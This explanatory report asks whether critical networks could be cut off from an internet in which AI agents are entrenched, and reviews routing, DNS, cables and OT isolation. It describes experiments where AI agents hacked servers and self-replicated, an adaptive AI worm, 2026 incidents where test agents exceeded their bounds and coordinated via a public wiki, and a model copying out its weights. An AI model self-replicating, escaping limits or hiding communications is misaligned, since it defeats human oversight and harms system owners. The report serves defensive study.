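# Could critical networks be partitioned from a compromised internet if AI agents were entrenched in it?

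## How networks are joined, and what it means to partition them

Partitioning means deliberately separating a set of networks from the internet so that they keep working among themselves. Governments and utilities already plan for it as a defence against hostile states and criminals. Another reason appeared in 2026, when AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of test environments onto the internet, and researchers watched AI models copy themselves from machine to machine in controlled tests. Agents would be entrenched if they ran on many machines without the owners' consent and could return after defenders removed them from some.

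Suppose a government's advisers report that AI agents are entrenched in the internet. The agents are running on company servers, rented cloud computers and home equipment in dozens of countries, and nobody can remove them all. Power, water, payments, hospitals and emergency calls all depend to some degree on the same internet. The government has to decide what to disconnect, and from what. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes a game in which players acting as senior US security officials faced a similar crisis. Many thought that existing systems could be fatally compromised, and that the country would need secure communications and backup systems for its critical infrastructure. How separate such systems could be depends on how the internet's networks are joined.

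### How a message crosses the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, with no central switch. Each autonomous system is a network, or group of networks, run under one routing policy by a single operator, such as a phone company, a university or a large bank. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted 77,900 of them in January 2026 in the routing table for IPv4, the older of the two address systems in use. About 11,400 carried traffic for other networks. The remaining 66,500 were at the edge, meaning they carried only their own traffic.

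When a hospital clerk emails a supplier abroad, the clerk's computer has the supplier's name, such as example.org, but needs a numerical address. It gets one from the Domain Name System (DNS), which DE-CIX's *How does the internet work* compares to a telephone directory. According to the Internet Society, 12 independent organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory from more than 1,900 machines around the world. A query from Japan may reach a machine in Tokyo, while a query to the same address from Europe may reach one in Amsterdam. People need the directory more than software does, because a program that already has the numerical address can skip the lookup.

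The email then has to cross several networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find a path. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour's router compares the announcement with those stored from other neighbours, selects the best path, and passes it on with itself as the next step. When a path disappears, the network sends a withdrawal. The neighbour's router then searches its stored announcements for another path, and passes the withdrawal on only if it finds none.

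That last step matters to anyone who wants to cut a network off, because BGP repairs gaps automatically and in the same way whether a fire or a government caused them. Huston points out that there is no single authoritative view of the routing table, since every router has its own and they differ. An official who orders a partition therefore cannot check in one place whether it is complete or whether BGP has repaired the gap.

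Routing depends on physical buildings and cables. The Internet Society's *What is Internet Peering?* (2020) describes peering as an arrangement in which networks agree to swap traffic freely. They often do so at an internet exchange point, a site where many networks connect. The Internet Society (2025) counted 1,102 exchange points listed in one database in September 2025. They are unevenly spread, and the Internet Society's *IXP Tracker* lists 31 countries and territories that have large population centres but no reported exchange point. In those places, a message between two local networks may travel abroad and back, so cutting foreign links could break domestic traffic too.

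Submarine cables carry more than 99% of the data that travels between continents, according to TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm. Its map (TeleGeography, 2026) shows 694 cable systems, some still planned, and 1,893 landing stations. Single buildings can also matter a lot. When the Ramses telecommunications exchange in Cairo burned on 7 July 2025, the loss was visible in routing tables worldwide, and the Cairo stock exchange suspended trading.

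But a list of exchange points and landing stations would miss much of the traffic. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon run their own long-haul networks, separate from the public backbones. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists more than 60 cables in which these companies have invested. Such companies have been the largest users of international capacity since 2017, and the capacity they deployed more than tripled between 2021 and 2025. Two large networks can also connect through a private link without using an exchange point, and a satellite terminal needs no local cable.

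### Office computers and the machines that run plants

Much of what a government would want to save is operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. OT differs from office computers in ways that make sudden disconnection awkward. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the main differences in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Plant operators often cannot reboot a frozen computer as an office worker would, because the process it controls is continuous and an outage takes days or weeks to plan. OT commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Many OT devices lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and software updates need thorough testing before they are installed.

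OT used to be isolated. It ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols, and few outsiders could have communicated with it. Then operators replaced the old equipment with cheaper standard networking gear, and managers wanted data from the plant. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, lists the benefits of connecting it: real-time analytics, predictive maintenance, and remote monitoring and administration. Equipment vendors also log in remotely to fix problems.

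The connections include shared services as well as data feeds. In joint guidance with international partners, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists services that OT often shares with the office side, among them log-in systems, DNS, digital certificates, clocks, storage and backups. A pump can turn without the internet, but the screen used to control it may well need a log-in server at head office.

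Payment, hospital record and emergency dispatch systems pose a different problem because much of their work is exchanging messages between distant sites. The same guidance accepts that complete physical isolation of each site may not be feasible where core operations depend on internet-facing services or are widely dispersed. These systems need a partition that keeps working links among the parts inside it, and those links mostly run over fibre owned by telecoms carriers. The guidance tells operators to treat any carrier's service as "untrusted and potentially hostile" and to use dedicated devices to encrypt everything that crosses it.

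### Degrees of separation

"Disconnected" can mean several things. The mildest is filtering, in which a firewall or router blocks listed addresses or types of traffic and lets everything else through. Filtering is weak against entrenched agents because an agent on a newly infected machine has an address that nobody has listed. Filters are also set in software, so an intruder who gains control of the router can remove them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre classes access lists and route blocking as "administrative" controls, which it rates as "minimally effective" and acceptable only as a stopgap.

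With whitelisting, the operator blocks everything except approved sites or users. This closes off most of the internet but still lets in everything from the approved sites. If the list includes a large cloud provider, as a modern hospital's probably must, the filter won't block an agent running inside an approved service.

Operators can go further and withdraw their network's routes, so that routers elsewhere no longer have a path to its addresses. The cable still works, so a neighbour whose router misses or ignores the withdrawal can keep delivering traffic over it, as can anyone who has set a route by hand. Machines inside the network can still send packets out unless the operators also remove the outward routes. A vendor's private line or a satellite terminal that never depended on those routes also keeps working.

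Operators can remove these possibilities by unplugging the links, but they may miss links that aren't in their records, and hostile software may already be inside. Some operators keep one exception, a data diode, which is a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A plant can then send readings out while nothing comes back in. Diodes are easy to get wrong because many protocols expect a reply and stall without one.

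An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. If the gap is permanent, the operator doesn't have to find and disconnect cables in a crisis. People still carry updates, settings and reports across it on memory sticks and laptops, which can also carry malicious code.

The strongest partition is a separately built network, with its own cables, switches, computers, clocks and log-in system. The Australian guidance counts an OT network as physically separate only if it doesn't share even a signal repeater with other networks and nobody outside can control its backup generators. Such a network still gets its equipment and software from suppliers who are on the internet. NCSC warns that the products operators buy may contain hidden or undocumented devices.

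Stronger degrees of partition take longer to put in place. An engineer can change a filter in minutes and disconnect a cable in an afternoon, but building a second network takes more than a week. A government that starts planning on the day of the warning can choose only among the weaker degrees, plus any stronger separation already built for another reason.

### Three different aims

Discussions of "turning off the internet" tend to conflate three aims. The first is to shut down the whole internet so that the agents can neither spread nor coordinate. Vermeer (2025) examines this aim in another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, and doubts that it is achievable. The second is to isolate a country by cutting its links abroad while domestic traffic continues. The third and narrowest is to isolate only critical networks and leave the rest of the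 internet running with the agents still on it.

Success means something different in each case. A global shutdown fails if the agents keep some usable path to one another. National isolation does nothing about agents already on machines inside the border, as they are in the scenario above. Isolating critical networks requires only that the agents cannot reach those networks, and in principle it could succeed even if they remained active everywhere else. The great difficulty of shutting down the internet therefore does not in itself show that a power grid cannot be cut off from it. Vermeer expressly left network segmentation out of the analysis as a more local measure.

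The narrowest aim is to partition critical networks from a compromised internet, and official planning includes a version of it. Through its CI Fortify programme, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) asks operators to be able both to isolate their vital OT and its supporting systems for three months while critical services continue, and to rebuild those systems completely. The programme addresses threats from foreign states and criminals rather than AI agents, though much of the engineering would be the same.

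### Five conditions for a partition

Such a partition can work only if warning comes in time, the boundary is complete, nothing inside it is compromised, the network can run on its own, and it can keep running until it is safe to reconnect. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other four are met.

In the RAND exercise, players learned at once that a massive cyberattack was under way, but about a week of game time passed before they heard that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. A government that waited to learn this before disconnecting anything would have given the agents a week to move into the networks it meant to save. It could instead disconnect networks before it knows the cause, and the Australian guidance does tell operators to decide in advance what will trigger each step of isolation. The government would then have to accept that it will sometimes disconnect networks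 because of a false alarm.

A single overlooked connection can defeat a boundary. NCSC gives the example of an undocumented, unsecured radio link inside an OT network. A water company with such a link could disconnect every cable on its plans and still be reachable from a van parked outside, or from any infected machine with a suitable radio. Operators also have reason to leave some connections open, because stopping certain data flows is dangerous. NCSC advises exempting those flows from isolation and protecting them with hardware such as data diodes.

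A network may already be compromised before it is isolated. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reported that when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched its own CI Fortify programme, it told operators to plan as if intruders already had a foothold in the OT network. For example, a few lines of code in a substation could be set to open the breakers ten days after the last contact with the outside. An industrial controller has too little memory to run a large AI model, but it has room for code that an agent left behind. Isolation would not remove this code and might trigger it. The remedy is to rebuild from a trusted copy, meaning software, settings or data known to predate the compromise or to have escaped it, which the operator must have stored safely beforehand.

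A partition fails if it stops the service it was meant to protect, even if it separates the networks completely. This can happen when a system cannot run alone, as with Colonial Pipeline, which carries refined fuel across the eastern United States. In 2021 intruders breached the company's office computers, and the company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of the pipeline. Fuel shortages on the east coast lasted a week. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites the case as evidence of how far operational technology (OT) depends on office systems.

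Even a good partition becomes less secure over time. Isolated systems miss security patches, and so do the machines that scan memory sticks for malicious code before anyone plugs them in. By the third month, a scanner could accept a stick that an up-to-date one would have rejected. Meanwhile, operators compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair engineers. Most isolation plans assume that the outside threat will eventually recede, but entrenched agents might remain. A network that reconnected after three months would then be exposed to them while running software three months out of date.

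## Experiments and incidents: can AI agents become entrenched online?

To become entrenched, AI agents would have to break into a machine, run a model there or keep a link to one elsewhere, repeat this on other machines, and return after defenders had cleaned some of them. In laboratories, researchers have got agents to do all of this except return after a cleanup. In 2026, agents got into other organisations' systems on the open internet, but in the known cases they appear to have been pursuing an assigned task rather than trying to survive.

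### Copying a model onto a hacked server

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 hacked into a server and installed a working language model there in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, did so in 81%. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, report the results in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave each agent one prompt, which told it to break into the server, take its login details and install the model, and no human help. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered questions. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 29 of 40 counting the runs in which it refused to try.

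The two Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own systems, where the agents had no access to them. The 81% is therefore the rate at which one model succeeded in installing a different one.

The step-by-step results show that nearly all of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was in systems administration. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but then usually failed to move about 119 gigabytes of weights across and start the model. Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 of 36 runs and rarely failed afterwards. The experiment can't show much about progress in hacking because the targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw, no intrusion detection, and login details stored where an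 intruder could find them, and the prompt gave the target's address.

Some open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Air and colleagues then started it once on a rented machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, with each copy attacking the next machine.

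That chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would happen. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rates at the first, second and third steps were 19%, 9% and 6%. If the steps were independent, an unbroken chain of three would occur about once in a thousand attempts. A copy that fails can try again, so an agent that kept trying could succeed more often than this. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, hackable servers with suitable GPUs.

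In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as saying the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment doesn't show an AI that nobody could shut down, because the researchers stopped the chain themselves after three steps and no defender had tried to remove a copy and keep it out.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

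A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so owners can stop them by patching those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The researchers had given every machine common security flaws.

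On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached the seventh generation of copies. It also read security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. Organisations often take months to install fixes, so such a worm could exploit newly disclosed flaws before they are patched.

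Individual attacks failed more often than the 62% suggests. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, an AI newsletter, multiplied the success rates for finding a flaw (about 80%), exploiting it (53%) and copying the worm across (88%), and got about 37% for a complete attack. The worm did better than that over a week because other copies kept attacking machines where the first attempt had failed. Repeated attempts could also help it retake a machine that somebody had cleaned but not patched. But the averages measure how far the worm spread, and the results could be quite different if defenders were cleaning machines at the same time.

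The worm ran its model on stolen computing power. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to it. The attacker paid nothing for each new infection, and no AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model.

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an outside assessment from 2026, therefore treats the worm as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that network segmentation, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching all still break the worm's paths. That is encouraging for a partition, because even a worm that can work out how to exploit many kinds of flaw needs a route to the machine.

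In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a set of tests called RepliBench, which split self-replication into separate skills. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models did well at obtaining computing power, such as by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to maintain access to it over time. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is more useful for showing which skills are hard than for judging the limits of current agents.

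### Small models on cheap devices

The Palisade copies needed GPU servers, and the worm needed at least one. If agents could run on televisions and other household electronics, they could use far more machines, and far fewer owners would notice. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested how close this is. They concluded that small models may be only months away from replicating on such devices, and that the copies would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point.

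A model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. It installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code. Keeping notes from earlier attempts helped the 9-billion-parameter model a great deal, raising its success rate from about 45% in early generations to 84% in later ones. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, made no measurable difference.

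As of October, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, did the whole job, reaching all 8 devices on a simulated network in 4 of 5 trials, but it was too large to run on the devices. Anthropic's researchers had left the devices' remote-access port without a password, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

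A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes of memory, and it needs more for the text it is processing. That exceeds the total memory of a typical cheap TV box (2 to 4 gigabytes) and of many phones (8 to 12 gigabytes), and would leave an ordinary 16-gigabyte laptop almost nothing for its operating system. A gaming computer whose graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes could run the model, and the 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs in the Palisade experiment could run it easily.

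*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) tested the low end of this range on a home-automation board with 4 gigabytes of memory. A 1-billion-parameter model produced text faster than Saxton could read it, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. A 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 gigabytes, and the board had only 3 free. This suggests that a household device can easily run a small language model, but probably not one that could plan a break-in.

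One of two ways around this is to split a model across several devices. Anthropic's team ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model needs 13 gigabytes, or less than one gigabyte per box. But the split model was slow, producing 0.39 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word). That is about 34,000 tokens a day, and an agent can easily use that many on a single difficult machine. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing devices would take 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter one.

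The other is the worm's arrangement, in which a weak device holds no model and sends its queries to one running on a GPU elsewhere. A smart oven could take part in an attack this way. A capable agent can't fit on one cheap device today, as the size objection says, but such devices could still be part of a larger network of agents.

### What the escaped agents were doing

In all three experiments, people told the agents to spread or set them up to do it. The 2026 incidents are better evidence of what agents do without being asked.

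OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The case became public on 21 July 2026. The agents were taking a hacking test before release, and OpenAI had turned off their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. In other cases, Anthropic found three intrusions in its own test logs, and agents used a public wiki as a message board. If a partitioned network whitelisted any site that the public can edit, agents could pass messages through that site without needing a channel of their own.

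The number of cases grew through the autumn. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing. AI companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had gone beyond the bounds of their tests. Many of the newly reported cases involved databases and websites that were already public. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, who helped investigate a batch that included US and Canadian government sites, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary".

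Some of these agents had no hacking task. One was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, ran into obstacles, and began testing for security flaws as another way to get the records. That is worrying, but it isn't entrenchment, because once the agent has the records it has no more use for the website and no obvious reason to copy itself or to come back after someone removes it. Sabin describes agents getting into systems but mentions none that installed itself on an outside machine to keep running. An agent under test also presumably depends on its developer's computers to run, and the developer can switch those off.

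Models have tried to preserve themselves in experiments designed to provoke such behavior. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials. Air and colleagues also cite AISI, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

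The evidence that current agents want to persist, in any sense of "want", is weak. I don't think this matters much, because agents could become entrenched without wanting to persist.

A criminal or a government can order an agent to spread, as the researchers did. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents than about AI getting out of control. An agent with a very long task also has a practical reason to stay running, since it can't finish the task if somebody shuts it down.

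### Amodei's forecast and its critics

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI agents acting together could, within 6 to 12 months, take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a group of hijacked machines under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, so the forecast is still open. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics and seemed to be extrapolating from studies of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

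Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify objected that the internet runs on too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover. The worm experiment partly addresses this objection, since one program handled Linux, Windows and small devices without advance knowledge of their flaws. But it did so on 33 machines that the researchers had made vulnerable, and the internet has tens of thousands of separately run networks. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, gave a better reply, which was that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Agents that held one machine in a hundred, and couldn't be dislodged, would be enough to make a government think about partitioning off its power grid.

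Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of computing as a limit on AI swarms. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and chips. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can see the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, the attacker has to pay for the computing, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". In the laboratory, the worm avoided that cost by stealing computing. Outside the laboratory, the limit would be how much computing it could steal, as Air and colleagues concede that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They also point out that the theft would be harder to detect than it might seem, because large model transfers and heavy GPU use are routine where such GPUs are installed.

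Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their reasoning. The forecast is also open to suspicion because Anthropic sells AI, and a frightening forecast advertises how powerful its product is. Most of the people quoted on either side work for firms that sell security. This concern about commercial motives applies less to the experiments. Palisade published its code and run records, university researchers led the worm study, and Anthropic itself reported that small models still failed to replicate from end to end.

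Those experiments make a persistent botnet of some size plausible within Amodei's timeframe, particularly if a person launches it, but they don't support the claim about the entire internet. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, also a security company, made the more defensible point that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous".

### What each version of the threat demands of a partition

Agents on household devices would be slow to spread and very slow to remove. If each device took 28 to 51 hours to prepare another, growing from one device to a million would take 20 doublings, or roughly three to six weeks. Failures and the search for targets would add more time. Internet providers could notice in time if they were watching for TV boxes that download large models. Critical networks would have to cut off homes, including the laptops of engineers who log in from there, and banks and hospitals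 would lose their usual contact with customers and patients. The worst problem is that the outside might stay unsafe for years, because nobody can make millions of owners in dozens of countries clean or throw out their televisions.

In data centres, agents could run much stronger models and copy themselves much faster. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. If operators of critical networks waited to confirm an intrusion before partitioning, they would act far too late. Data centres do have professional staff who can switch off the power, but hospitals, payment firms and utilities rent computers in the same buildings. Operators would have to leave the cloud outside the boundary, which they could do only if they had already arranged to work without it.

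If agents were already inside critical networks, as state hackers have been, cutting the outside links would be less effective, but it might still hinder them. In the worm's design, a copy on a weak machine relies on a GPU elsewhere, so it could not plan if the partition separated the two. It would still have any stolen passwords and any code it had been told to run later, and a single GPU server inside the boundary could let it plan again. Operators would have to search for such servers and rebuild the affected machines from trusted copies of their software while keeping the service running.

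A government probably wouldn't know at first which of these cases it faced, and agents could be in all three places at once. If officials wrongly assumed that the agents were only on household devices, they might keep the big cloud providers inside the boundary, leaving agents in those clouds on the same network as the hospitals.

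## Cutting routes, names and cables: analyses and past cases

A government that didn't know where the agents were might want to turn off the whole internet. In the RAND study, Vermeer asks whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of its government or of humanity. Vermeer considers three methods: stopping the routing between networks, disabling the DNS, and disconnecting exchange points and cables. A government could combine them, but Vermeer doubts that any would work reliably. Large parts of the internet have gone offline for other reasons, in Egypt in 2011 and later at CenturyLink and Facebook, and those cases show which of the doubts are justified.

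### Stopping the routing

The routing method depends on the Tier 1 providers, large carriers that reach the whole internet through free traffic-exchange agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, Vermeer expects that nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. Alternatively, they could block new BGP sessions and then prolong the outage by ignoring other networks' route withdrawals.

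For this to work, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all these companies at the same moment. Nobody publishes a definitive list of them, and most are probably based outside the United States. The companies would also have to stop routing quickly, although other networks' monitoring systems would probably detect the anomaly and filter it or roll it back. And the AI would have to be unable to set up its own fast routes through smaller carriers and private networks. Vermeer considers this last assumption especially unrealistic for a highly capable AI.

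The study overstates the number of autonomous systems when it says that all of the roughly 200,000 would have to withdraw their routes to make the internet completely unreachable. An automated count dated 17 October 2026 on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, listed 79,532 in the IPv4 routing table. Huston (2025), in *A Day in the Life of BGP*, counted 83,739 in May 2025, including networks that use only the newer IPv6 addresses. Even registered autonomous systems, many of them inactive, number about 120,400, according to *The ASN Stats Report* on iamroot.tech, a personal site. The error makes little difference to the argument, because a government could not command 80,000 separate organisations either.

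It matters more whether the Tier 1 providers would be enough. Huston found that the ten most connected networks account for 82% of all links between IPv4 networks, and that most networks are no more than two steps from this core. These figures seem to favour the routing method, but they come from a single router at the edge of the internet, which receives only the paths its neighbours pass on. Such a view often misses direct links between two regional networks, or between a cloud company and a local internet provider, and these are the links most likely to survive if the core stopped routing.

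Vermeer also considers an attack on the certificates that networks can use to check routing messages. Five regional registries are at the root of this system, which makes them one of the internet's few central points of control. The study concentrates on BGPSec, a scheme that has hardly spread. In a small 2022 survey, only 15% of respondents had reviewed or tested it. A simpler scheme is much more common, and in the October 2026 count, about 55% of IPv4 address blocks had a valid signed record naming the autonomous system allowed to announce them. A registry that issued false records could make many networks reject genuine routes, so the certificate attack is probably stronger than the study suggests. Deleting the records would do much less, because routers normally accept blocks that have none. Also, only one of the five registries is in the United States, and an operator who noticed the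 attack could stop checking the records.

### Disabling names

The DNS looks easier to disable because fewer organisations would have to act. Nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore suggests that this might be the most tractable method, but still says that gaining control of all 12 at once would be extremely difficult.

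A government could try to change the file that all the root servers load, which may be quicker than taking over their operators. The American company Verisign publishes this file, and ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, oversees it. But the operators would notice the change at once and could keep using the old file.

Even if every root server went down, many intermediate servers would still have local copies of the root file and of recent answers, so names would keep working until those copies expired. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day. An agent could use that day to save every address it needed, if it hadn't already. Vermeer also objects that DNS is "a solution to a human problem", which a clever AI might not need.

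This objection is strong because the agents would lose only a convenience, while hospitals, banks and the engineers hunting for the agents would lose most of their working tools. The measure is worth taking only if the agents turn out to be unusually dependent on names.

### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Unplugging equipment avoids the problem of rerouting, because software can't send data over a disconnected link, but the number of links makes this difficult. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to disconnect them, with the agreement of nearly every government. Private links between companies, satellites and connections within each country would still remain. Vermeer calls complete disconnection physically impossible on any useful timescale.

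Partial disconnection is more realistic. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. It is less clear how much this would hinder the agents, because they can do a great deal with very little capacity.

The model that agents copied in the Palisade experiment was about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 2.6 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If congestion slowed the connection to 1 megabit per second, sending the model would take 11 days, but a 1,000-word message would still arrive in a twentieth of a second. Cutting the big cables would therefore greatly slow copying between continents, but would do almost nothing to stop agents already in place from coordinating.

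### What the study leaves open

The three methods could stop agents from spreading, or at least slow them down, but none of them removes agents from infected machines. People would still have to clean those machines, and Vermeer points out that they would have to organise this work without the internet. The work would be slow because they couldn't download tools or email the machines' owners. If they reconnected before finishing, the remaining agents could carry on. A five-day shutdown is therefore useful only if defenders can do most of the cleaning in that time.

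The study's pessimistic conclusions apply only to measures with global reach that the United States could take by itself. The study leaves out local measures, such as network segmentation and cutting the power to data centres, but says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. A global shutdown looks hopeless because many foreign companies would have to act at the same moment and because other people's networks contain so many spare paths, but neither problem applies to a water company that disconnects itself.

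### Egypt cuts itself off, 2011

On 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered a shutdown that took most of the country off the internet. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the events from routing records and from the stray traffic that a country's computers constantly send out. The cut began at 22:12 UTC and lasted five and a half days. About 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared within 20 minutes, and only 176 were left by 23:30, according to Lantern's summary of the study. Lantern makes software for getting round censorship.

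Egypt's internet providers withdrew their own routes, apparently because officials telephoned them, so nobody had to hack a router or cut a cable. Scientific American reported that five major providers went offline one after another, about three minutes apart. Tom's Hardware's *Egyptian Government Orders ISPs to Switch Off* reported at the time that fibre-optic links between Europe and Asia that pass through Egypt seemed to be unaffected.

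Observers gave different figures for how much of Egypt's internet was left, because they were looking from different places and at slightly different times. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Watching Egypt disappear from the Internet* reported a fall from 2,903 networks to 327, while the monitoring firm Renesys saw about 3,500 routes vanish.

The cut wasn't complete, partly by choice. Noor, a provider that served about 8% of Egypt's internet users according to OpenNet Initiative's *Egypt's Internet Blackout* (2011), stayed online, as did one of its customers, the Egyptian stock exchange. *Connectivity status for Egypt* (O'Brien, 2011), a post to a network engineers' mailing list, confirmed that both were offline by 31 January. A government trying to break up a protest can tolerate a gap of this size, but it could defeat a partition against agents. If one Noor customer also had a private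 line to a disconnected bank, agents on that customer's machines could have reached the bank.

Egypt reconnected almost as fast as it had disconnected. Routes began to reappear at 09:29 UTC on 2 February, and more than 2,500 address blocks were back 27 minutes later. The providers had left their equipment intact, so they only had to announce their routes again. The case is strong evidence that a country can leave and rejoin the internet quickly if a few companies obey orders. It is poor evidence on whether essential services such as hospitals and banks could still reach one another, because the measurements only show whether outsiders could reach Egyptian networks.

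Routing records can also fail to show a disconnection. Libya shut down its internet a few weeks later, and Dainotti and colleagues found signs that its government had tried blocking traffic with firewalls before withdrawing routes. A firewall discards packets without changing the routes the network announces, so outside routers still list the network as reachable. Anyone checking a partition would have to send test traffic across the boundary as well as look at the routing table.

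### A Tier 1 provider fails, 2020

On 30 August 2020, CenturyLink, one of the Tier 1 providers that Vermeer would want to control, stopped working for about five hours. A customer had asked it to block traffic from one address. Medina and Kesavan explain in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* that CenturyLink wrote the filter with wildcards in place of the address. The company distributed the filter through an extension to BGP, and the filter shut down the BGP sessions that had delivered it. Each time the routers restarted the sessions, they received the filter again, and the sessions shut down again.

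Other networks routed around the failure. *August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020) is an account by the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's systems began moving traffic to five other large carriers within seconds. Within eight minutes they had stopped using CenturyLink in 48 cities, and connection errors had fallen by more than half. Cloudflare saw worldwide traffic fall by only 3.5%, and CenturyLink's own internet customers in the United States accounted for nearly all of the drop.

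The internet can lose a Tier 1 provider with little disruption. This supports the view that a global shutdown would require nearly all of them to stop, but it doesn't show what would happen if they all stopped together, because Cloudflare would then have had none of its five substitutes.

The failure also showed how little control a company has over the routes that other networks announce for it. Many customers withdrew their routes from CenturyLink so that traffic would take another path, but CenturyLink kept announcing them. The monitoring company ThousandEyes, where Medina and Kesavan worked, withdrew its routes, refused those that CenturyLink sent, announced its own through another carrier and finally shut down the port connecting the two networks. CenturyLink still told its neighbours that it could reach ThousandEyes.

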